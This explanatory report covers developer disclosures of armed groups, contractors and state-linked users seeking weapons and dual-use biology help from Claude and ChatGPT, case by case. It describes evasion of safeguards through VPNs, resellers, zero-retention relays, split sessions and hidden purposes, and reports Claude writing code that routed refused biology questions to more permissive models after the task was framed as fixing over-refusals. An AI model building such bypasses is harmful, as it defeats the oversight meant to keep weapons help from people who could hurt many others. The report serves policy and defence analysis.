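# Attempts by armed groups and states to get weapons help from AI models: what developers have disclosed and what the rules leave uncovered

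## What does it mean to seek weapons help from an AI model, and who does it?

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, disclosed that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group went back to Claude to find out why.

The account appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), alongside five other cases involving conventional weapons, three in China and two in Russia, and five cases of biological research that could also serve a weapons programme. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are general-purpose products that people mostly use for writing, office work and programming. Seeking weapons help means turning to such a product for help with designing, building, buying, aiming or using a weapon.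 Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms that limit what customers may do with Claude, forbids weapons design and development. AI that armed forces buy under contract is a separate subject.

### What a model can supply, and what it cannot

The simplest help a model can give is to answer a question. Matthew Livelsberger, the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to police (Fortune, 2025). A search engine could probably have answered most of those questions. A model offers more when it combines scattered information and tailors it to one person's problem. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research survey backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, identifies this as the way models reduce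 the expertise needed for weapons work, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

Writing software is a larger contribution, because modern missiles and attack drones need guidance, navigation and control software to work out where they are, where they should go and how to steer there. Engineers who can write such code are scarce and expensive. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gave models a simulated drone and let them write flight code, fly it, read the results and revise, as an engineer would between test flights. Stronger models managed the easier tasks, weaker ones mostly failed, and some of the hardest settings were too difficult for any model. Real users already work in a similar loop. The Yemeni group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one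 writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code.

People also use models to plan research. One scientist outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about avian influenza over several weeks, asking for help designing studies, analyzing data and choosing experiments.

Users also seek help with paperwork, which is probably important because a weapons programme needs budgets, approvals and parts as well as engineering. A user in China had Claude draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and after each draft told it to act as a hostile expert reviewer so that the next version would be harder to fault. Another user got a complete grant application from Claude in about an hour. It was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and Claude supplied the central hypothesis,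 experimental design and statistical plan. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to write tender documents and requests for price quotes in three languages. Anthropic notes that each of these procurement requests looked mundane on its own, which made the activity hard to spot.

None of this help produces a physical weapon by itself. Anthropic says a language model cannot yet mill an airframe, and its researchers expect access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint "for now". They also concede that nothing replaces testing in hardware, which their own simulations leave out. The Yemeni group had to supply its own rocket and a place to fire it. In all four cases where users developed weapons systems, they already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. The biological cases were similar. The smallpox-family application described high-containment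 facilities, and the influenza group probably had physical samples of the virus. A model is therefore likely to be most useful to people who have a workshop or a laboratory but are short of programmers, analysts or clerks. Someone with only a laptop can get information from a model but still needs the materials, equipment and hands-on expertise.

### The basic terms

Conventional weapons are guns, bombs, missiles and armed drones, along with the systems that aim them. CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The category depends on the payload, so a missile is conventional if it carries ordinary explosive but not if it carries a nuclear warhead, even though the same software may steer it in both cases.

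Dual use describes anything with both peaceful and harmful uses. Several states pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, for example, and doctors now inject tiny amounts of it to treat migraine. The Moscow procurement manager wanted German-made magnetic sensors and said that the Russian customer needed them for civilian biomedical work, but nobody can verify that claim from the sensors alone. Stated intent is a poor guide too. Anthropic observes that users who openly state malicious aims tend to be unsophisticated, since careful ones will present the work as medicine or defence. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme believed that they were doing basic or defensive research.

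Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. It is hard to measure because no one can observe what would have happened without the model. Anthropic looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth, but its chapter on cyberattacks describes it more narrowly, as the additional harm that AI caused. If a team uses a model to finish its rocket guidance software in a month instead of a year, it has gained a lot of uplift in the ordinary sense, but none in the narrower sense if the rocket then fails and causes no additional harm.

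Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machines. The developer then cannot monitor how it is used or cut off access. Anthropic tested several open-weight models from Chinese developers on the same targeting and drone tasks and found that they performed worse than the best closed models but were still capable enough to cause concern.

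### Four kinds of user

Developers use the term "threat actor" for a person or group they judge to be misusing a model. Threat actors differ widely in their resources.

Lone individuals mostly ask questions. Most of the public evidence about them comes from outside the developers' disclosures, which are the accounts companies publish of misuse they have found. The police made Livelsberger's searches public. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, based on a leak, that hundreds of people had reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025, and that some received step-by-step guides. It is unclear how many of them intended to act on the answers, because curiosity, fiction and research would all produce similar requests.

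Armed groups are the smallest category, with only the Yemeni case among Anthropic's six. Anthropic does not name the group. According to the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the context clearly points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen. El Deeb (2026), in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, reports that Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, called it "unreasonable and illogical" that they would rely on open sources to develop weapons. The identification rests mainly on the Houthis' control of the territory. It is a reasonable inference, since a missile programme would be hard to run there without their knowledge, but Anthropic has published nothing that proves the users were members.

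Freelance and commercial suppliers do weapons work for money, often alongside ordinary jobs. Anthropic judges that a small freelance team in Russia was behind an attempt to build a swarm of autonomous attack drones. It linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which were used only for civilian freelance work. This group also includes the Moscow procurement manager, who worked for a design bureau and bought goods for customers including the Russian government and defence industry.

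State-linked users are those with evidence of ties to a government, its armed forces or its research institutes. One user in China built software for jamming radars and planning attacks on air defences, and Anthropic connected that user to Chinese research institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Another user, who described leading a three-person team of defence intelligence writers, had Claude draft briefings on foreign microwave weapons for senior officials. Several of the biologists worked on state-supported programmes. Anthropic withholds the names of their countries and does not claim that they intended harm, so "state-linked" here refers only to a user's government ties, whatever the purpose of the work.

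It is not always clear which group a user belongs to. The Russian freelancers had ties to a regional university and said they had money from the Ministry of Defence, which Anthropic could not verify. If the claim is true, they would count as state-linked. The user with the torpedo proposal posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector, but Anthropic assessed that the user was probably a Chinese defence company hoping to sell to the Chinese navy.

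### Why "rogue state" is a poor guide

People discussing weapons and hostile governments often use the phrase "rogue states". American officials used it in the 1990s for Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, points out that no objective criteria ever defined it. Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, spoke of nations that "exhibit a chronic inability to engage constructively with the outside world", which could describe many governments. The Clinton administration replaced the label with "states of concern" in June 2000, though later American politicians brought it back.

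Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, welcomed the label's removal and described the label as a way to stigmatise countries and build support for measures against them. Robert Litwak of the Woodrow Wilson Center, in a 2001 newspaper commentary that survives as the University of Vermont's *CRITIQUE/ROGUE STATE TALK*, added that the label had no standing in international law and that Washington applied it selectively. O'Sullivan grants that the listed countries shared certain conduct, including the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction and support for terrorism, but she objects that the label lumped them together and ruled out every policy except punishment.

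A simpler problem with applying the label to AI misuse is that it covers the wrong countries. Five of the six conventional weapons cases that Anthropic disclosed involve China or Russia, and neither was on the original list, although some commentators have since applied the term to Russia. In the same publication, but outside the weapons chapter, Anthropic also reported that a user with links to Iran had Claude compile targeting recommendations against American naval forces from public data. However, these disclosures can't be used to rank states, because they only show who used one company's product and got caught. A government that relied on open-weight models at home would not appear in them.

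### What a developer can see

Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually pieced together weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public records. An AI developer can see the work while it is under way. Unless the service keeps no records, the company holds the requests, the answers and often the files, plus data about the account and its connection. Coding tools reveal even more because the model has access to the user's project. The Russian drone team loaded its software onto real circuit boards during sessions with Claude, so investigators could tell that the project had gone beyond theory. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators combine their own detection tools with tips from partners and open sources, and attribute activity to someone "where the evidence allows".

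The evidence often does not show who a user is or what they are working on. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI serves China, so users there connect through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make traffic appear to come from another country. Others go through resellers, middlemen who pass on many people's requests. The account behind the smallpox-family grant turned out to be a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some services operate under zero data retention, meaning the developer does not keep the content of requests. One platform for virologists used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. Users also split a project across many sessions so that no single conversation reveals it.

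Even a developer that reads everything on its own system sees only part of a project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages. The virologists' platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and the Chinese user with the radar-jamming software ran a second model on an internal network. Developers also can't see what happens in a workshop, or who is directing the work, unless the user mentions it. Anthropic could not tie the torpedo proposal to a specific organisation, and OpenAI had the same difficulty with the Chinese propaganda accounts described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Governments may know more, but data on how states use AI is often classified.

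### How misuse reporting reached weapons

Regular public reporting of this kind is less than three years old. OpenAI began in February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), which it prepared with Microsoft. The two companies had found five hacking groups, two with links to China and one each with links to Iran, North Korea and Russia, using OpenAI's services for translation, research and basic coding. OpenAI judged that its models gave them only "limited, incremental capabilities". The report was about cyberattacks, but the Russian group's research into satellite communications and radar imaging was an early sign of military interest. That May, OpenAI reported on covert propaganda in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024).

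Google and Anthropic also began publishing threat reports, which OpenAI welcomed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025). In the October 2025 report of the same title, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks in total. Their summary listed surveillance, scams, cyberattacks and influence operations, and they concluded that threat actors were using AI to speed up old methods without gaining new offensive capability. OpenAI's June 2026 report covered only influence operations.

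Anthropic's September 2026 publication broke with that pattern. It presented conventional weapons software as a new category of misuse, and the company believed it was the first to publish evidence that people might be using its product to work towards biological weapons. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, attributes the change to better models. He says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at improving a drone or a missile's software. More searching may also have contributed. Anthropic found most of the conventional cases through internal investigations into suspected weapons development, and it does not say how often it had looked for such work before.

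## What has been disclosed about missiles, drones and other conventional weapons?

Anthropic published its six conventional-weapons cases on 10 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the publication covers activity Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. All six users or groups worked with ordinary commercial models, and none had access to Fable or Mythos, the company's strongest. Anthropic labels each operation with a code beginning GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

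| Case | Who, and how sure Anthropic is | Use of Claude | How far the work got | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen: rocket and missiles (GTG-87001) | A "cell" in the north; Anthropic names no organisation | Guidance software, simulation, fault-finding | One rocket test, apparently a failure | Bans, information to partners; an offline toolkit survives |
| Russia: drone swarm (GTG-27005) | Probably freelancers with university ties; state funding unverified | Coordination, target selection, final guidance | Simulation, and code on real circuit boards | Bans |
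| China: anti-torpedo system (GTG-17001) | Probably tied to a defence manufacturer that Anthropic cannot identify | Specification, proposal, parts of the aiming software | Documents ready for review, partial software | Ban |
| China: electronic warfare (GTG-17002) | Defence researcher with links to military institutions | Software to plan jamming and attacks on air defences | Twelve versions of a suite of about 16 modules | Bans; the user also had a second model |
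| Russia: procurement (GTG-27006) | Self-described procurement manager in Moscow; some customers unconfirmed | Supplier searches, tenders, quote requests | One building contract; deliveries of goods unclear | Ban, watch for new accounts |
| China: directed-energy weapons (GTG-17003) | Self-described defence intelligence writer | Research on weapons and suppliers | Briefings and long reports | Ban, watch for related accounts |

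Anthropic mentions blocking requests during the work only in the Yemeni case. For the other five, it describes what the users obtained and the ban that followed, so it is hard to tell how many of their requests were blocked.

### The rocket and missile programmes in Yemen

The Yemeni group was running three programmes at once. The first was a guided rocket that used a cheap computer of the sort found in phones and was meant to home in on its target at the end of its flight. The second was a multi-stage ballistic missile with a stated range goal above 2,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Sanaa, the Yemeni capital, to Tel Aviv. The third was a family of missile designs that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. A rocket carries such a vehicle to high altitude, and it then glides towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound, manoeuvring on the way. Harisi (2026) points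 out in *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* that people normally associate this technology with the most advanced military powers.

Listing a range goal or a glide vehicle in a plan doesn't show that the group could build such a missile. Anthropic doesn't say how much work the group did on either missile, and the rocket is the only one of the three that it reports having flown.

The group used Claude mainly for guidance, navigation and control software. It had Claude adapt a freely available autopilot to the group's own computer, write and adjust the code for steering and estimating position, and run a simulated flight. It did this through Claude Code, a version of the model for programmers that can write and run code inside a user's project.

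Anthropic says the group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. The people in charge assigned tasks to separate copies of Claude for coding, research and review, much as the head of a small engineering team would. Software companies use AI agents in the same way, and a separate reviewer can catch mistakes that the writer missed. But the reviewing copy also worked from code and simulations, so it could find programming errors more easily than differences between the real rocket's behavior and the simulated one's.

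Anthropic says its safeguards blocked "many, but not all" of the group's requests. The group hid what it wanted the software for and spread the work over several sessions. The requests were probably also harder to identify because much autopilot code would be the same in a survey drone. Anthropic does not say how many requests it blocked or which ones mattered, so the refusals could have delayed the group by a week or by six months. The company has since launched classifiers aimed at weapons development and high-yield explosives.

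The group then carried out a field test, but Anthropic did not see the launch. It infers that the launch failed because the group returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. This is good evidence that something did go wrong, but the cause could have been the rocket's motor, structure, electronics or software. Anthropic doesn't say which of these was at fault, whether Claude had written the relevant code, or whether Claude helped with the diagnosis. It also says it has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, which is a weaker claim than saying the group didn't, and it acknowledges that its view of the overall programme was limited.

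Anthropic banned the accounts it connected with the group and shared information about the threat with partners in government and industry. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software such as MATLAB. The group has lost the assistant that helped it write the code, but it can still test changes in simulation before it fires another rocket.

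In Yemen, Anthropic's ban ended the group's known access to Claude, but the company could not reach the toolkit, any code the group had saved or the rocket hardware. Nothing in its account suggests that the programmes themselves stopped. Anthropic's general description of its response therefore looks too strong. The company says that "disrupted" means banning every account it could link to an actor, "which shut down the whole operation".

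### Were the Yemeni users Houthis?

Anthropic never names the Houthis, and the journalists who did differed widely in their confidence. AFP's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) called Houthi involvement likely. CNN wrote that the account "appears to point to" the group. The headline of Harisi's article attributed the work to "Yemeni rebels" without qualification. By November, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, had put the Houthis in the title of *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026).

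Circumstantial evidence does support the connection. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* reports that the Houthis increasingly assemble and manufacture arms inside Yemen, draw on suppliers across the Indian Ocean and are trying to build up their stocks of long-range precision weapons. A guided rocket and a long-range missile would suit that effort. The timing also fits, as AFP reported that the Houthis were in the middle of an offensive towards the Bab al-Mandab strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, when Anthropic published its findings.

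Hazam al-Assad of the Houthi political bureau issued a denial, telling El Deeb that the movement's forces already have modern and varied production capabilities. An official in his position would probably deny it even if it were true. Still, his argument has some merit. The Century Foundation traces some of the movement's plans to Tehran, and a force that can get missile designs from Iran has less need to work out guidance software with a commercial chatbot. But a movement that wants to depend less on Iran would have a reason to try.

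It is also unclear how the users were connected to the Houthis. They might have belonged to the movement's main missile organisation, to a small team on its edges, or to a private workshop that hoped to sell it something. Even if the authorities consented to the rocket test, the leadership may never have heard of the Claude accounts. The connection matters legally because the United States designates the movement a foreign terrorist organisation, but the users' presence in Houthi territory is not enough to establish what that connection was.

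### The Russian drone swarm

The Russian team was trying to build a swarm of first-person-view attack drones, small aircraft that explode when they hit their target. A pilot normally steers such drones using video from an onboard camera, but the team wanted them to fly without one. It called the project "DronDoc" or "Serafim" and began in mid-May 2026, using accounts it had opened around the previous winter. Anthropic's publication covers activity up to August, so the work it describes probably took a little over three months at most.

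In that time the team used Claude to write most of the main parts of a control system. Some of the software let drones in a swarm share information and keep working together after some were lost. A small language model on board chose between attacking, observing and returning to base. Other parts steered a drone into its target and sent the command to detonate. Still others listened for other drones or tried to locate the other side's drone pilots.

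Anthropic says the team designed the system's onboard model to select a target and order the detonation without human approval, and that "person" was one of the target types. Anthropic does not report that any of these drones flew or attacked anybody.

The project's purpose is much clearer than in most dual-use cases. The team trained its image-recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted detected objects into "enemy" and "friendly", and instructed the system not to target Russian equipment. A civilian drone project might need to recognise vehicles, but it would not need to classify Russian ones as friendly. The team also repeatedly used the same strike point in Donetsk Oblast, in eastern Ukraine, for demonstrations.

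The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards so that the electronics could respond to simulated conditions. This is a serious stage of development, where many faults first appear, but it is well short of flying a swarm over a battlefield, where the drones would have to cope with jamming, weather and broken parts. Anthropic has separately tested how well models write drone software, also in simulation.

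Anthropic is fairly confident that this was a small freelance team and not a Russian state body. It links the members to a regional university that has a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. The members said they had funding from the defence ministry and two state technology programmes, but Anthropic could not confirm any of it. If the claims were true, the members would have been working at least partly for the state, even as freelancers. They reached Claude through rented servers that hid their location. Some of their accounts did only civilian work, and to an investigator any one of these would have looked like the account of a programmer earning a living.

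Anthropic banned the accounts. Claude Code had been writing directly into the team's own files, however, so the team presumably still has the code.

### The Chinese anti-torpedo proposal

A warship has very little time to respond to an incoming torpedo. One defence is to fire a weapon at the torpedo, using a fire control system to work out where to aim and when to fire. The user in this case was developing such a system, and Claude mostly produced documents for it.

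The central document was a technical specification in Chinese, meant to win a Chinese defence manufacturer's approval so that the project could move on to certification and operational testing. The documents also included the 200-page proposal that Claude had repeatedly criticised in the role of a hostile reviewer, and a slide deck for executives. The user also had Claude compare the design with particular American systems, using public information, and write a briefing in Chinese on the US Navy's equipment.

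Claude also helped write parts of the fire control software and drew up tests for it. Anthropic says the model shortened the work on certification papers, compliance documents and the aiming logic. It does not report that anyone built the system or tested it at sea, and a polished proposal can describe a weapon that performs badly. But until there is a weapon to try, a procurement office has to judge a project largely on its documents, and a proposal that has already survived several rounds of hostile questions would have a better chance of getting funded.

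The attribution here is weaker than in the other Chinese cases. The user posed as an American manufacturer, which seems inconsistent with the many Chinese documents written for Chinese approval, but Anthropic could not say which Chinese company was behind them.

Anthropic banned the account for breaking both its usage policy and its supported regions policy, which lists the places where it offers its services. A breach of the regions policy is much easier to establish, because the company needs to know only where the user is, not what the documents are for.

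### Targeting software for electronic warfare

Another user in China had Claude build a suite of about 16 software modules for planning electronic warfare, which means using radio and radar signals to find, jam or deceive an opponent's equipment. The suite took in information about an opponent's radars, missile sites, command posts and communications. It then calculated what the radars could detect and how well jamming would work, ranked the targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over a campaign of several days. Claude worked on everything from the underlying physics to the operator's screens, through 12 versions. It also drafted targeting instructions in Chinese.

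Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, major air bases, and batteries of American-made Patriot and Taiwanese-made Tien Kung air-defence missiles. The suite also modelled the areas that Patriot and THAAD, another American system, could defend.

Armed forces plan for wars they may never fight, and researchers build war games, so a default scenario should not be read as an order to attack. Anthropic also doesn't say how good the underlying information was. A program that ranks targets using wrong radar ranges will produce a list that looks authoritative but is useless. Anthropic itself says that its counts of the weapons systems mentioned most often in the conversations show what the user cared about, not what the user could do. Even so, Taiwan was a telling choice for a researcher with ties to the Chinese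 army, and software that matches jamming missions to named sites is closer to operational planning than to academic study.

This case has the best-supported attribution of the three Chinese cases. Anthropic bases the link to the army's Academy of Military Sciences on account data and material that its safeguards had flagged. It concludes that the user was a defence researcher but does not say that the academy ordered the work. The link could mean anything from employment to a joint project.

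The user had also connected the suite to the second model on the internal network. Banning the Claude accounts could not affect that model, so the suite probably still works in some form, although a weaker model might be worse at extending it. Anthropic faced the same problem in Mali, where, according to The Next Web, a consultant had used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it.

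### Buying dual-use goods for Russia

The Moscow procurement manager used Claude to help with purchasing, not to write weapons software. Besides the German magnetic sensors, the manager sought several thousand solar wafers suitable for spacecraft, oxygen equipment for aircrews, and computing and encryption systems offered through a Russian state platform for defence purchases. The manager also won a separate contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

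Much of this was clerical work done quickly. Claude and some browser-automation tools collected prices from online marketplaces, found links for about 40 items per tender, and merged the results into spreadsheets and project-management software. Claude also drafted letters to suppliers and shippers, including one that changed the recipient of an order the manager described as already on its way.

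The rest concerned how to get European goods into Russia. Claude looked for middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong, calculated the cost of each step in an existing unofficial import route, and wrote emails that described the buyer only as someone doing foreign outreach for an unnamed research organisation. The manager's briefings to the director were much franker. They cited the European controls that applied, stated that direct supply was blocked, and presented the indirect route as a way around the restrictions through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction".

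Those briefings explain how Anthropic could understand the case and why others like it are so hard to spot. A price quote request, a search for distributors, a tender document or a change of delivery address looks the same whether the goods are going to a hospital or an arms factory. Companies routinely ask AI models for such things, and a filter that treated them as suspicious would mostly stop honest purchasing clerks. Unlike code that steers a drone into a person, a spreadsheet of supplier prices usually contains no evidence of its purpose. That evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the contrast between what the manager told suppliers and what the manager told the boss.

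If the buyer had been more careful and written those briefings without Claude, Anthropic would have seen only a user in Russia asking for quotes on sensors and oxygen equipment. It could still have banned the account for breaking its location rules, if it had identified the user's location despite the virtual private network, but it would have had little reason to describe the case as weapons procurement.

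Even with the briefings, the link to weapons is stronger for some orders than for others. For some, the manager cited contracts with the Russian government or defence industry. For others, Anthropic could not confirm who the final customer was. One order involved a hospital, which is not a weapon, although the National Guard was paying for it. It is also unclear how many of the goods reached Russia. Anthropic banned the account and set up monitoring for attempts to open new ones.

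### Intelligence on directed-energy weapons

Directed-energy weapons attack with concentrated energy, such as a laser beam or a burst of microwaves, instead of a projectile. High-power microwaves interest armed forces because they can disable the electronics of many drones at once. In the last of the six cases, a user in China wanted to know what the United States had in this field and who was making it.

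Over dozens of sessions, the user asked Claude about particular weapons, including a vehicle-mounted microwave system whose existence had become public only days before. Much of the work was to identify the device that generates the microwaves and the company that supplied it. Claude compared the candidates, estimated a probability for each and revised its estimates as more information came in. It also traced the reported ownership of possible suppliers. According to Anthropic, the user wanted to reverse-engineer the weapon, find ways to counter it and compare it with Chinese systems. Anthropic doesn't say whether the user identified the right device.

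The written output included a 23-page report on microwave programmes, briefings for restricted circulation among senior party, military or security officials, and appendices of around 45 pages. The user ranked sources by credibility, borrowed analytical methods from Western intelligence agencies and had Claude draft requests for public records to a foreign military office. Anthropic's term for this, "state-grade tradecraft", describes the quality of the work, and good analysts in universities and consultancies do many of the same things. The briefings' intended readers are better evidence of a government connection, but the only information about them comes from the user's own requests, and Anthropic does not name an employer.

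All the collection Anthropic describes used public or commercially available sources. That makes this the mildest of the six cases in one respect, since defence analysts in every large country read procurement notices and company filings about their rivals' weapons. Safeguards probably could not tell hostile readers from the rest by their questions alone. Anthropic banned the account and began watching for related ones. A three-person team with the same databases could continue without Claude, but it would have to do more of the reading itself.

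## What has been disclosed about biological weapons, toxins and poisons?

The purpose of biological research is seldom as obvious as that of the Russian drone team, which told its software to spare Russian vehicles. Anthropic does not claim to know what the work was for in any of its five biological cases. The users were working scientists, and the company writes that it does "not assert that they intended harm". It did not name their institutions or countries, because identifying people who may have done nothing wrong could put them in danger.

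Anthropic screens biological requests with a classifier, a separate program that scores requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. How much it blocked varied widely.

| Research | What the classifier blocked | What Claude still helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya grant application | All requests about the application | Later, editing research write-ups |
| Avian influenza | High-risk work on stronger models | Weeks of planning, analysis and writing on the weakest models |
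| Orthopoxvirus grant application | Nothing | The whole application |
| Venom peptide atlas | Little or nothing | The atlas, and a program to design new molecules |
| Toxin redesign | Little or nothing | Redesign work and progress reports |

### Why one experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon

If a laboratory works out what allows a bird virus to infect mammals, health officials can use the finding to recognise a dangerous strain while it is still confined to poultry farms, but someone who wanted to start a pandemic could use it as a goal. Research on weakening viruses can also be misused. Scientists developing a safe vaccine strain look for the genes that help a virus cause disease so that they can remove them, but the findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to keep or strengthen those genes.

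Toxins have a similar history. The CIA stockpiled saxitoxin, which comes from algae that contaminate shellfish, as a suicide and assassination agent in the 1950s and 1960s. Neuroscientists now rely on it to study how nerves send signals.

In all these examples, the experiment and the data can be identical. The cases differ in who gets the results and what they do next, which a grant application is unlikely to reveal.

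Even an honest answer from the scientist may not settle the matter, because scientists do not always know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme ultimately aimed to create, produce and weaponise biological agents, but most of its researchers were not told this. Ken Alibek, a microbiologist who became its first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. A junior Biopreparat researcher with access to Claude would probably have asked questions that looked like ordinary microbiology, and could have sincerely denied working on a weapon.

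Biopreparat shows that a weapons programme can hide behind civilian research. That doesn't make any particular state-funded virologist likely to work for one, since governments also fund a great deal of virology to protect their citizens and soldiers from disease.

### The chikungunya application

In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which means genetically altering an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain, so that it would spread more easily and evade the immune system better.

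The classifier stopped every exchange about the application. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The investigation led to the virologists' platform that hid its customers' questions by using a service with zero data retention. The platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

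Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that had bypassed its regional blocks, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks the platform's developer was using new consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists kept accessing Claude through partner services that retained no data. Claude wrote much of the code that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

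The chikungunya research also continued, and this time Claude helped by editing some of the project's documents. Anthropic infers from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The documents described the changes to the virus mostly as losses of function rather than gains. That description could have been accurate or a disguise, and Anthropic doesn't say which.

NBC News, as quoted by the American news site Common Dreams, wrote that Anthropic had blocked all of these researchers' attempts. That is true of the grant application but not of the later editing. The applicants may also have got their help elsewhere. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic didn't name the other model that received the requests Claude refused, or say whether it answered them.

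### Avian influenza on the weakest models

The influenza researcher, whom Anthropic also discovered in May 2026, was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals and why it can cause severe disease beyond the lungs. These viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections. Almost nobody is immune to them, but they don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. A strain that did could cause a pandemic, which is why health agencies want to know what to look for and why Anthropic considered the work dangerous.

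All the evidence suggests that the research plan was at a very early stage. But Anthropic concluded that it concerned a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and that the group probably had the laboratory and samples to pursue it.

No block stopped this work. Anthropic's classifiers guard its stronger models against high-risk requests of this sort, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5, both from the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic had put lighter safeguards on its older models because its tests showed they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The company considers the case a partial success because the safeguards kept the researcher away from models that would have been more useful.

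Anthropic calls the help "primarily clerical". That seems to understate it slightly, because Anthropic reports in the same account that Claude helped to come up with studies, design them and decide which experiments should come first, work that would normally earn a human assistant credit on the paper. But a weak model can do these tasks badly, and Anthropic bases its low estimate of the benefit on its finding that neither model can do biology at an expert level.

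### The orthopoxvirus application

The requests for the orthopoxvirus application, by contrast, all went to Opus 5, a far more capable model, and the classifier did not block them. They came from a reseller's customer and concerned a state-associated laboratory for infectious diseases. The applicants proposed to find out which viral genes switch off one of the body's defences and to confirm that a virus without such a gene causes less disease in mice.

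Anthropic says the classifier did not act because the stated aim was a weaker virus and the research was dual-use. There is a good argument for allowing such work. Orthopoxviruses include mpox, which caused a global outbreak in 2022, and a filter that blocked every study of how these viruses overcome the immune system would also block vaccine research. But someone could also use such a study to learn which genes make a poxvirus more dangerous.

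The suspicious signs were mostly in the account. Someone had opened it with a randomly generated email address shortly before use, and its operator logged in through proxies shared with a banned network of fake accounts. The account then exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. These signs are good evidence about the reseller but much weaker evidence about the scientist, who was one of more than a dozen customers and may have known nothing about how the reseller ran its business.

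### Venoms and toxins

The last two projects involved substances that can't spread between people. In one, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides from several groups of animals. These small protein-like molecules cause many of a venom's effects. The researcher then turned the atlas into a program that generated and optimised new versions of the molecules.

The declared goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. This is plausible, and Gounder mentions that the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity trace back to the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. But the atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis. Some of these derive from toxins on the common control list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate export controls to keep materials out of chemical and biological weapons programmes.

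Anthropic was also concerned because the research belonged to a state-supported programme, and because international compliance assessments had raised worries about interest there in this class of toxins, including the use of AI to turn them into weapons. The assessments are probably the most serious background evidence in any of the five cases, but they concern a country's suspected activities and don't show that this researcher took part in them.

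The other researcher used Claude to redesign various toxins by computer, also under a national programme and with mostly medical aims. The work extended to part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus that the World Health Organization ranks among the greatest epidemic threats. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral proteins vague.

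This instruction is hard to interpret. Scientists sometimes withhold details to keep them from rivals or because they haven't yet filed a patent, and a defensive programme may have secrecy rules. People running a weapons programme would also want vague reports. Whatever the reason, Anthropic probably learned more about the project than some of the people who received the reports.

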